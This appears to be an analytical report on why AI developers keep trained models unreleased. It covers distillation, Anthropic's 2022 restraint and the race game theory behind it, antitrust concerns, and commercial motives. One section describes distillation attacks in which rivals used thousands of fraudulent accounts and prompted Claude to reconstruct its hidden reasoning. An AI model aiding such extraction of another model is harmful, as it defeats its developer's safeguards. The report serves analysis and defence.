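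Training a small model on text that a large model has written or scored usually takes much less computation than training it to match the large model's probabilities over trillions of tokens. A common procedure is to have the large model attempt many programming tasks, run the programs it writes, and keep only those that work. Anthropic hasn't published the sizes of Opus and Sonnet, but suppose Opus had ten times as many active parameters. If Opus wrote a trillion tokens and Anthropic kept a tenth of them to train Sonnet, serving about 1.1 trillion tokens with Sonnet instead of Opus would save as much computation as the writing and training used. A popular model could serve that many tokens quickly, so it is economically plausible that Anthropic kept Opus in-house to train Sonnet.

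In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that, contrary to some rumours, no larger or more expensive model had been involved "in any way" in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took this to rule out training data written by Claude 3.5 Opus.

The two statements may be about different models. Amodei wrote that Sonnet was trained 9 to 12 months earlier (late January to late April 2024) and released 15 months after GPT-4 (June 2024). Both dates fit the first version of Sonnet, but SemiAnalysis was writing about the second.

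| Model | Released | SemiAnalysis, December 2024 | Amodei, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Does not link it to Opus | Denies that a larger model was involved |
| Improved 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | Opus supplied data and scores | Not mentioned separately |
| 3.5 Opus | Never | Trained successfully but withheld | Not mentioned |

Both could be literally true if Anthropic trained the first Sonnet without a larger model and then used Opus to improve it. But the denial seems to cover more than the June version. Amodei wrote "in any way", and he compared Sonnet's present performance with that of DeepSeek's new models, so most readers would think he meant the Sonnet then on sale. If he knew that Opus had helped to train that version, his denial was misleading, though accurate on a narrow reading.

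Amodei was in a position to know, but he also had a reason to play down any larger model's role in training Sonnet. He was arguing that DeepSeek's low training costs were less remarkable than they looked, and said Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If a much more expensive model had helped train it, that figure would have left out much of the cost. Patel and colleagues named no source for their account, and used it to argue that larger models were still improving as expected, a claim that a successful Opus would support.

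In the same essay, Amodei wrote that AI companies spend some of their spare computing power on bigger models that are unfinished or did not come out right the first time. He did not name Opus, but this is another way Anthropic could have ended up with a large model it didn't sell.

Another weakness of the economic argument is that it would apply to almost any large model with a good smaller counterpart. Anthropic has since sold several Opus models alongside cheaper ones, including Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. If making a better Sonnet was enough reason to withhold Opus in 2024, something must have changed later, such as the size of the gap between the two models or the number of customers willing to pay for Opus. Amodei's denial is good evidence about the June Sonnet but weak evidence about the October one. The claim that Anthropic withheld 3.5 Opus because it was more useful for training other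 models comes from one research firm and remains unconfirmed.

### Teachers that developers also sold

Distillation is common, but most of the teacher models that developers have named were available to outsiders. Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and sold both. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 reasoning model along with six smaller models trained with R1's help. Mistral released Mistral Small 3.1 as an open model and sold access to Mistral Medium 3. All three companies used a large model as a teacher without having to withhold it, and those that sold their teachers earned money from both sizes.

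Sometimes a developer withholds a teacher model only temporarily. According to Wolfe, DeepSeek used R1 to train its general-purpose model V3, which it published a few weeks before R1. We would expect a short gap like this when the developer wants to finish the student first or hasn't finished preparing the teacher for the public. Teaching can also cause a short delay by using up chips. Running Behemoth over all of Maverick's text would take 9 million chip-hours, or more than five weeks on 10,000 chips, which couldn't serve customers during that time.

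Behemoth is unusual because Meta named it as a teacher but never released it. Few public documents seem to identify an unreleased teacher, but this is weak evidence that such teachers are rare, because developers seldom have to disclose how they trained a model. Meta itself left out most of the details. Busbridge and colleagues list Google's Gemma and Gemini models and Apple's AFM among those that benefited from distillation in pretraining, but outsiders can't infer from a developer's use of distillation whether it released the teacher. A company with a strong unreleased teacher would also have little reason to mention it, since rivals could learn how far ahead the company was and how it had made its cheaper models so good.

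## Restraint meant to avoid speeding up a race

If one company releases a striking model, rivals may launch their own sooner, cut testing short and spend more on training the next one. A developer that worries about this might hold back a model even if it were safe, legal and profitable to sell. The best-known example is Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model. OpenAI had staged the release of GPT-2 to limit misuse, but Anthropic was at least as worried about how other developers would react.

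### Claude in 2022

Anthropic was about a year old and had roughly 50 employees when it trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME magazine, describes the staff as in awe of the model, which was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. Launching it could have made the company rich and famous, but that summer Amodei decided against it, and Anthropic kept testing the model's safety in-house. About three months later, on 30 November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment across the industry. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, according to NDTV.

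Anthropic and Amodei have explained the decision several times, with changing emphasis:

| Account | Reasons given for holding Claude back |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's essay, March 2023 | To use Claude for safety research, in keeping with a general wish not to speed up AI progress |
| TIME profile, 2024 | To continue safety testing and to avoid triggering a race |
| Interview with Amodei, February 2026 | To avoid an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely |

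The race is most prominent in the latest account, but it is already implicit in the earliest, which suggests that Amodei did not add it with hindsight. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explained that the company generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to accelerate progress, and that it was also careful about demonstrating new abilities. As an example, it said that Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude "now that the gap between it and the public state of the art is ...". The size of that gap would not have mattered if safety testing had been the only concern.

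The two reasons are also hard to separate. One harm of a race is that developers have less time to test, so a company that wanted more time for testing would also have reason to fear a race. Nobody has shown which reason mattered more to Amodei in 2022.

All three accounts come from Anthropic or its chief executive and date from after ChatGPT's success. In the 2026 interview (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026), Amodei offered the story of Claude as proof that Anthropic meant what it said, just after the host suggested that the public distrusts companies that claim to be doing good. The 2023 essay is the best evidence of the three because Anthropic wrote it within a year of the decision, but there is no public record from the summer of 2022.

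### The race as a game

Amodei compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies have each finished a powerful chatbot. Launching it earns a company $200 million, but every launch also makes the race faster and more careless, which eventually costs each company $150 million in accidents and lost public trust. A company that launches alone ends up $50 million better off, while its rival loses $150 million. If both launch, each earns $200 million but loses $300 million, leaving it $100 million worse off.

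| $ million | B holds back | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 0, B 0 | A −150, B +50 |
| A launches | A +50, B −150 | A −100, B −100 |

A does better by launching whatever B does. If B holds back, A gains $50 million instead of nothing, and if B launches, A loses $100 million instead of $150 million. B is in the same position, so both launch and each loses $100 million, although both would have done better if neither had launched. This happens because each company bears only half of the harm its launch causes.

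Repetition can change the result. Suppose the companies face the same choice with every new model, and each holds back only until the other launches, after which both launch every time. By launching now, A gains $50 million once and loses $100 million in every later round. If A counts each round as worth a fraction w of the one before, restraint pays when

100 × w / (1 − w) > 50

which means when w is more than one-third. A start-up that might run out of money before the next round would give the future less weight than that. Repetition also does little good if the first launch decides who leads for years. Amodei called the situation in 2022 "kind of a one-time overhang", since a few companies knew how powerful the models were and the public did not. Once somebody had launched, no company could restore that situation by holding back its next model.

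An outside rule works more directly. In the table, a fine of more than $50 million for launching would make restraint the better choice for each company, whatever the other did. But the rule would have to apply to everyone able to launch. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei wrote that American frontier models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. An American rule that delayed launches for longer than that might only change who launched first.

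Anthropic did not behave as the table predicts. It held back while others did, and by Amodei's account it launched once ChatGPT had started the race anyway. That is sensible if the first launch does most of the damage. Suppose the first launch costs both companies $250 million and a second adds only $50 million:

| $ million | B holds back | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 0, B 0 | A −250, B −50 |
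| A launches | A −50, B −250 | A −100, B −100 |

Now A does best by doing whatever B does. If the companies have to choose at the same time, A should hold back only if it thinks there is less than a 25% chance that B will launch. At exactly 25%, A expects to lose $62.5 million either way. (A would need less confidence in B if it could catch up quickly after B's launch.)

Two companies that can see each other holding back may both continue to do so. But a company that learns of a rival's chatbot without learning that the rival has shelved it may decide to launch first. Anthropic didn't publish its explanation for holding Claude back until more than three months after ChatGPT appeared, so anyone at OpenAI who heard about Claude in the autumn of 2022 probably wouldn't have known that Anthropic was holding it back.

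### Whether the restraint worked

Rumours of Anthropic's project seem to have sped up OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a Reuters report from June 2026, cites four people familiar with the matter who said the rumours reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022. Altman told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT about two weeks later. The sources said OpenAI had at one point considered launching a chat-based assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023.

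If that account is right, whether Anthropic's restraint delayed the race depends on the alternative:

| What Anthropic might have done | When the race might have started |
|---|---|
| Launched Claude in late summer 2022 | About September 2022 |
| Trained Claude and held it back, as it did | 30 November 2022 |
| Never trained Claude, or kept it completely secret | Perhaps March 2023 |

Anthropic delayed the race by about three months by holding Claude back instead of launching it, which fits Amodei's estimate that the world "probably gained a few months". But it may have brought the race forward by a similar amount compared with never having built Claude.

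The evidence that rumours of Claude hurried OpenAI is good enough to take seriously, because four people cited a specific order and a specific month. But they are anonymous, and they spoke three and a half years later, when the two companies were feuding and competing to sell shares. The March 2023 date is even less certain, because OpenAI had only considered it.

An older account explains the timing of ChatGPT's launch without involving Anthropic. According to a February 2023 Forbes article quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI shelved the chatbot in the autumn to work on tools for particular fields. It returned to the chatbot in November, after those tools failed to catch on among its own staff and while image generators such as Stable Diffusion were attracting attention. Forbes published the article within three months of the launch, but OpenAI's executives had little reason to tell a reporter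 that they were reacting to a rival. The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI could already have been looking for something to launch when it heard the rumours. In that case, ChatGPT might have come out that winter even if Claude had never existed.

Reuters' account also supports Anthropic's side of the argument. If a rumour was enough to make OpenAI produce a chatbot in two weeks, a public launch of Claude in September would surely have done the same. OpenAI already had staff working on a "super-assistant" and, separately, a chat interface, so it could have responded quickly. It is less certain that Claude would have set off the same rush among investors and the public. ChatGPT's popularity surprised even its makers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes that "None of us were that enamored by it". A similar product from a little-known company of 50 people might have attracted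 much less notice.

Even if Anthropic gained three months, it is unclear how useful they were. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that slowing AI down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. It compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By that reasoning, three extra months with the models of 2022 were far less useful than three months would be now. The extra time might still have helped governments and the public prepare, but hardly anyone outside the industry knew there was anything to prepare for.

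The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to Perrigo, and Amodei thinks the company "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". Reuters reported that Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI. The size of the loss is weaker evidence of sincerity than it would normally be, because Amodei could not have known in the summer of 2022 how much he was giving up, and even OpenAI's staff did not foresee it months later. Many people concerned with AI safety took the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety ahead of money, and that reputation has helped the company since. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had been right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

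### The dispute over Claude 3

Anthropic's 2023 explanation amounted to a rule that a company may release a model once the public can already get something nearly as good. This is the marginal-risk argument applied to the harm from a faster race. Launching Claude after ChatGPT was out added much less of that harm than launching it first would have. In the second table above, A should likewise launch once B has.

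The rule allows a developer to catch up with the frontier but gives it no reason to move the frontier forward. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable publicly available model, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Some people felt the company had broken its word. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic claims that Anthropic's leaders had repeatedly given early investors, staff and others the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. The critic says the company then released models it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging that its policy had changed.

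Anthropic made no such promise in *Core views on AI safety*. It wrote that it must make every effort to keep its safety research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technology, but also that too much caution would leave careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier, where they could learn little about the serious risks. A reader could infer that Anthropic meant to stay close behind the leaders, and one employee reportedly described the strategy that way in 2023. An investor might well have heard the same in conversation. Without a record of those conversations, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's leaders made a promise, described a plan that later changed, or let people believe what they wanted to.

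By the time of Claude 3, Anthropic had also adopted the capability thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. These limits were based on how dangerous a model was, whereas the test in 2023 had been how far it was ahead of its rivals. A company can lead the industry and still comply with such limits, as long as its best model is below the threshold or has the required protections. This probably explains why the employees Perrigo interviewed saw no contradiction between Anthropic's caution and its position at the frontier.

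Amodei defends leading the field by arguing that it lets Anthropic start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies after Anthropic's. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in adopting it. He conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Judging whether the strategy reduces risk overall would require comparing the value of the copied practices with the harm done by faster progress, and nobody has a good way to measure either.

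### The revision of February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to pause training that applied regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026. A company that makes such a promise commits itself to the top row of the first table, where it gets the worst available result if its rival launches.

Anthropic withdrew the commitment on the grounds that pausing alone would leave less careful developers in the lead. That is reasonable, but any developer could say the same, since there will nearly always be a competitor that somebody considers less careful. OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases has the same weakness. Anthropic's argument also favors the most profitable course. That month Amodei said in a podcast interview, reported by Fortune (2026), that Anthropic was "under an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its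 safety work made this harder. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, responded to the revision by saying the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. She thinks Anthropic has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm its products do now. Two years before the revision, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned in Perrigo's profile that such voluntary commitments "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

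Anthropic could in principle have replaced its promise with a conditional one, to pause if the other leading developers did. When developers face this choice repeatedly, a conditional promise does more good than an unconditional one because it gives rivals a reason to hold back. If one developer will pause regardless, its rivals lose nothing by launching. But a conditional promise works only if the companies can check what the others are doing and can legally make such promises to each other.

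Without the old promise, Anthropic can still pause at its managers' discretion, as its delays in the autumn of 2026 showed.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that developers "pace the frontier", meaning that they take enough time to make each advance safe. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Companies need to know whether their rivals are keeping their commitments, and they could learn this from the evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support.

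Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably in public the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers across the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies reduced the value of their subscriptions by agreeing that progress should be slower than it would be under competition.

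American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down by itself, and several may do so independently, but they may not agree to do so. Replacing "hold back" with "keep prices high" and "launch" with "cut prices" would make the payoff table describe a cartel, whose members also profit from mutual restraint and are tempted to break it. Judges are therefore suspicious of such agreements even when the members offer a good reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that companies cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An agreement to slow AI down because racing is dangerous seems to rely on a similar argument.

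The suit's obvious weakness is that the plaintiffs must show an agreement. Four executives who publicly praise the same idea have not necessarily promised each other anything. An explicit deal to keep finished models off the market would be much easier to challenge, because customers could point to an existing product they could not buy.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further. They call the request for an exemption a ruse and argue that companies can structure safety talks properly without one.

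A slowdown could also protect whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and about to go public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. Karpf does not want the industry to regulate itself. If every company slowed down equally, the leader would keep its lead for longer, and its customers would have less reason to switch. Amodei's concern may be genuine, but courts and competitors have to consider an agreement's effects as well as its author's intentions.

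The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an exemption. President Trump at first rejected the calls for regulation. But on 29 September he published an accord of voluntary safety commitments signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). According to Amodei, the accord encourages the whole industry to take steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. Such steps would help companies see what their rivals are doing, but a voluntary accord provides no way to punish a company that breaks it.

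In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems could improve their own successors. Such a law would impose the limits from outside, so companies would not need to agree with each other to slow down.

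## Keeping the best model for the developer's own advantage

A developer can gain from keeping a model to itself, and it might then give safety as the public reason. In the decision rule from the start of this report, this gain appears mainly as A, the advantage the developer loses when rivals can use the model too. Outsiders have suggested that the gains include protection from copying, better products, more chips for research, and publicity. Developers have admitted to some of these motives, but usually for decisions about how to sell a model rather than whether to sell it.

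### Protection from copying

Anyone who can send questions to a model can collect its answers and train another model on them, which amounts to distillation without the owner's consent. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives these figures:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills it tried to copy |
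|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, using tools |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and using tools as an agent |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly got access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers.

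Copying on this scale can be cheap. Output from Claude Opus 4.6 costs $25 per million tokens. If each of MiniMax's exchanges produced 2,000 tokens (a figure assumed for illustration), the whole collection would have cost about $650,000 at that price. That would buy a lot of training material for a few valuable skills, but not a complete frontier model.

According to Anthropic, its competitor MiniMax was collecting answers from its models to learn from them when Anthropic released a new one, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. MiniMax could not have done this with an unreleased model. It would also have struggled with a model restricted to 50 known organisations, because thousands of false accounts would be easy to notice among so few customers.

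The evidence for the campaigns comes from Anthropic, which says it traced them through internet addresses and account data, in some cases with confirmation from other companies. Anthropic also used the episode to argue for export controls on chips, which it had long supported. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation for Fortune, described it as part of a long dispute over what counts as fraud and what is standard industry practice.

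In April 2026, *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* argued that the surest way to prevent copying is to deny access to the people who would do it. That is an outsider's inference. The remedies Anthropic listed in February all let it keep selling the model. They were better detection, stricter account checks, sharing information with other companies, and making Claude's answers less useful for training. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it added classifiers that look for attempted distillation.

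Developers admit to withholding part of a model for their own advantage. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, but showed users only a summary of its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists "competitive advantage" among the reasons, along with user experience and keeping the reasoning useful for monitoring. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took the phrase to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies training on its model's reasoning. By July 2026 Anthropic and Google were also hiding their models' raw reasoning, according to *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, an article from Mozilla AI, which makes a competing tool.

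Hiding a model's reasoning only partly protects it from being copied. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and Moonshot later also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. But hiding the reasoning costs the developer far less than giving up sales of the whole model, so fear of copying alone is a weak explanation for keeping a model off the market.

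### Better products than competitors can build

Developers sell model access to companies whose products compete with their own. Cursor's coding tool, for example, runs on models from several developers and competes with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. If a developer kept its best model for its own tool, customers who wanted that model would have to switch to that tool.

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that the best strategy depends on the developer's lead. A company that is far ahead can sell access at a high markup. If several companies have about equally good models, access becomes cheap and the profit comes from products. With a narrow lead, which the article attributed to OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, a developer might do best to use its strongest model to build products that competitors can't yet match.

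Cutting off competitors is expensive, though. Suppose makers of coding tools pay a developer $300 million a year for access and collect $500 million from their own customers. If the developer cuts them off, it has to capture 60% of that business to replace the lost $300 million, ignoring serving costs. It might manage that if no other model came close. If the toolmakers can switch to a rival's model that is nearly as good, they will probably keep most of their customers, and the developer will have lost $300 million in sales to the rival.

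No developer has acknowledged withholding a model for its own advantage. Altman rejected the idea in an interview that Big Technology quotes, saying of OpenAI's best technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands." He had a good commercial reason to say so, because customers would hesitate to rely on a supplier that might cut them off.

Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 also goes against the theory. When chips were short, the company planned to limit the model for subscribers to its own products but not for customers who paid by the token, including makers of competing tools. OpenAI did roughly the opposite when it kept GPT-4.5 only in ChatGPT, but by then cheaper models were often better, so this would have given ChatGPT little advantage.

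A developer can also favour its own systems while selling the model. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI's software preserved the hidden reasoning between steps and automatically condensed long conversations. Customers can store that reasoning in encrypted form and send it back to OpenAI, but they can't read it or move it to another company's model, which makes it harder for them to leave.

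### Chips for research

The chips that serve customers could instead run experiments or the AI agents that help a developer's researchers. In August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day at the prices customers pay, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). By October the figure was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), citing the company's November update. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

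If a thousand researchers each used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day, 250 days a year, the total would be $600 million. The true average is probably higher than the median, because a few people use far more than the rest. At the growth rate Emberson describes in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, the same thousand people would be using $38 billion worth a year after six more months. Such growth is unlikely to last that long, but research could soon compete with customers for a large share of the chips.

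These amounts are list prices, which are higher than OpenAI's costs if it sells access at a profit. They reflect what the company gives up only if customers would otherwise have bought the same computing. Some researchers value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people that posed a hypothetical trade, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to frontier agents.

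After OpenAI tightened security on Astra in August, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59.2% within a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. This suggests that a developer that served fewer customers would quickly find research uses for its spare chips.

None of this shows that OpenAI held back a model to save chips, because researchers can use a model that is also on sale. OpenAI came closest to admitting it when it said it was withdrawing GPT-4.5 from its API to concentrate on future models. Anthropic has acknowledged a strong interest in automating its research. In Mowshowitz's reading of its share-offering document, the company expects to lose to rivals unless its models help build their successors. That gives it a reason to reserve chips for research, but Mowshowitz's summary doesn't identify any model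 it kept off the market for that purpose.

### Publicity

A developer that announces a model is too dangerous to sell also signals to customers and investors that the model is powerful. Critics accused Anthropic of doing this as soon as it restricted Mythos Preview. According to a news report carried by TPI Media Group, awe at Anthropic's technology helps its business and would make the company more attractive if it sold shares. In the same report, David Sacks, who heads President Trump's council of technology advisers, accused Anthropic of a history of scare tactics, and the security expert Alex Stamos mocked its "marketing schtick".

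The restriction attracted attention. *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* reports that JPMorgan Chase was the only bank on the first list of partners, and that the board of an Asian bank soon called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could join. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI announced a hacking-focused version of GPT-5.4 for vetted users.

But the danger can be real even if the publicity is useful. Sacks and Stamos both accepted that the threat to cybersecurity was real, and Anthropic could support its claims with test results and software flaws that had been repaired. The charge would be much stronger if outside testers had found the model ordinary.

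Anthropic's other defence is that it gave up revenue. Its revenue was about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. If a new model would have increased that by a tenth, the pause in general releases that Anthropic announced in November costs it $560 million a month. Mythos Preview came two months before the launch of its public successor, but Anthropic probably didn't have enough chips to serve everyone who wanted the model, so it gave up less revenue than demand alone would suggest.

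A sceptic could reply that the publicity is worth more than the lost sales. At a market value of $1.42 trillion, a 1% rise in Anthropic's share price adds about $14 billion, equal to two years of those sales. Executives who own shares would benefit directly. But they would have to expect investors to welcome a delay, and investors might just as easily see it as a sign of trouble.

Investors seemed to welcome the November announcement. The shares opened roughly 7% higher, Nolan reports, and closed up 15.86%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). They had already risen 10.98% on the previous trading day, before Amodei published his essay.

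Investors had other reasons to buy Anthropic's shares that Monday. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) mentions a wider rally in AI shares, with Alphabet, Google's parent company, up 7.4%. Reuters had reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Some investors may also have been looking for a bargain, since the shares had fallen below their $83 offering price the week before. Subtracting Alphabet's gain from Anthropic's, as a crude allowance for the rally, leaves about 8.5 percentage points, less than Anthropic's shares had gained on the Friday.

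The stock was also new and volatile. It fell 6% in premarket trading the day after its debut, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). The announcement combined a training delay, a pause in releases, a transfer of staff to safety work and proposals for legislation, so nobody can tell which part investors liked.

Even a perfect measurement of the announcement's effect would show only what investors thought of the decision, which Amodei made before he could see their reaction. A fall in the share price would not have proved that he was sincere. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers Anthropic's wider record mixed. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in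 ways that are not obvious.

### Pressure to release

A developer that keeps its best model to itself still has to pay for chips. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, and its cash at $131 billion. The payments are spread over years, but Anthropic can't meet them without much higher sales or more money from investors, who will want to see customers paying for its models.

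Customers who can't get a developer's newest model may switch to an open model instead of using one of the developer's older ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. Fireworks, which runs models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice what OpenAI's API was handling at the end of March. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares Fable 5 with an open model that scored two points lower on a general index and cost 30% as much.

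Closed models also have a short lead over open ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each leading open model's score and found when a publicly sold closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their actual lead could be longer.

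Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity, by six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A developer that withholds a model because of hacking concerns therefore has somewhat more time to build safeguards before open models catch up and withholding it becomes pointless.

A short lead makes waiting less valuable, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model sells for a year from whenever it is launched. After serving costs, it earns $100 million a month while it is ahead of its rivals and $20 million a month once they have caught up. The developer can launch now or keep the model in-house for three months. Exclusive use is worth $50 million a month to its research, but only while rivals have nothing as good. Leaving expected harm aside:

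| Lead over rivals | Launch now | Sales after waiting | Research gain | Value of waiting (W) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | $1,200 million | $1,200 million | $150 million | $1,350 million | Wait |
| 4 months | $560 million | $320 million | $150 million | $470 million | Launch |
| 1 month | $320 million | $240 million | $50 million | $290 million | Launch |

A developer with a two-year lead can wait and still get its full year of high profits. If the lead is only four months, waiting uses up three of the four high-profit months and costs $240 million in sales, which is more than the research gain. Exclusive use would then have to be worth more than $80 million a month for waiting to be profitable.

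The example assumes that in-house use doesn't change the developer's lead. If a model speeds up research enough, the developer may pull further ahead while it waits. The Rundown AI reports that the evaluator METR found Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But Anthropic's staff can use a model while customers use it too. Withholding the model helps only by freeing chips and keeping it from rivals' researchers, so a developer deciding whether to wait should count only those benefits.

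### What would show that advantage decided the matter

The best evidence that a developer kept a model for its own advantage would be an internal document from the time of the decision, showing that the model had met the developer's safety conditions and that managers withheld it to gain an edge. Without such a document, outsiders would need to find an unreleased model that has adequate safeguards, could be sold at a profit with the chips available, and faces no government objection.

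Each kind of advantage should also produce different evidence. If the aim were better products, the model would appear in the developer's own tools while other companies could buy only older versions. If the aim were research, the developer would give its researchers more chips while still turning customers away. A developer afraid of copying would release the model once it had better defences against distillation, even if its misuse classifiers had not improved. Fable 5 came with both kinds of protection, so its timing doesn't show whether fear of copying or fear of misuse explains the delay. However, Anthropic's published tests of hacking ability make misuse the better-supported explanation.

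If a developer suddenly launched a model after a rival's release, without having added safeguards or gained chips, that would also be some evidence that it had kept the model back for its own advantage. But it might instead have worried about misuse and then concluded that its restraint no longer prevented much harm. Internal messages could show which explanation is right. Some may become public through the subscribers' antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, because the subscribers could demand relevant documents if the judge lets the case proceed.

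## Weak results, superseded models and fear of embarrassment

Many of the models that developers train but never sell would give nobody an advantage. Researchers built them to answer a question, or a better model replaced them before they were ready for customers. Denain and Wu estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 research computing went to the final training runs for released models, so OpenAI could have used the rest to train a great many experimental or superseded ones.

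Google's work on Parti, which draws pictures from written descriptions, shows how such models come about. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) describes four versions, with 350 million, 750 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters. The researchers trained all four on the same data so that differences in the pictures would come from size, and once they had made that comparison, the smaller models had served their purpose. Quality jumped between the 750-million and 3-billion versions. Human judges thought the 20-billion version matched the description better than the 3-billion one 62.7% of the time, though the two were about equal at drawing fruit, vegetables and plants.

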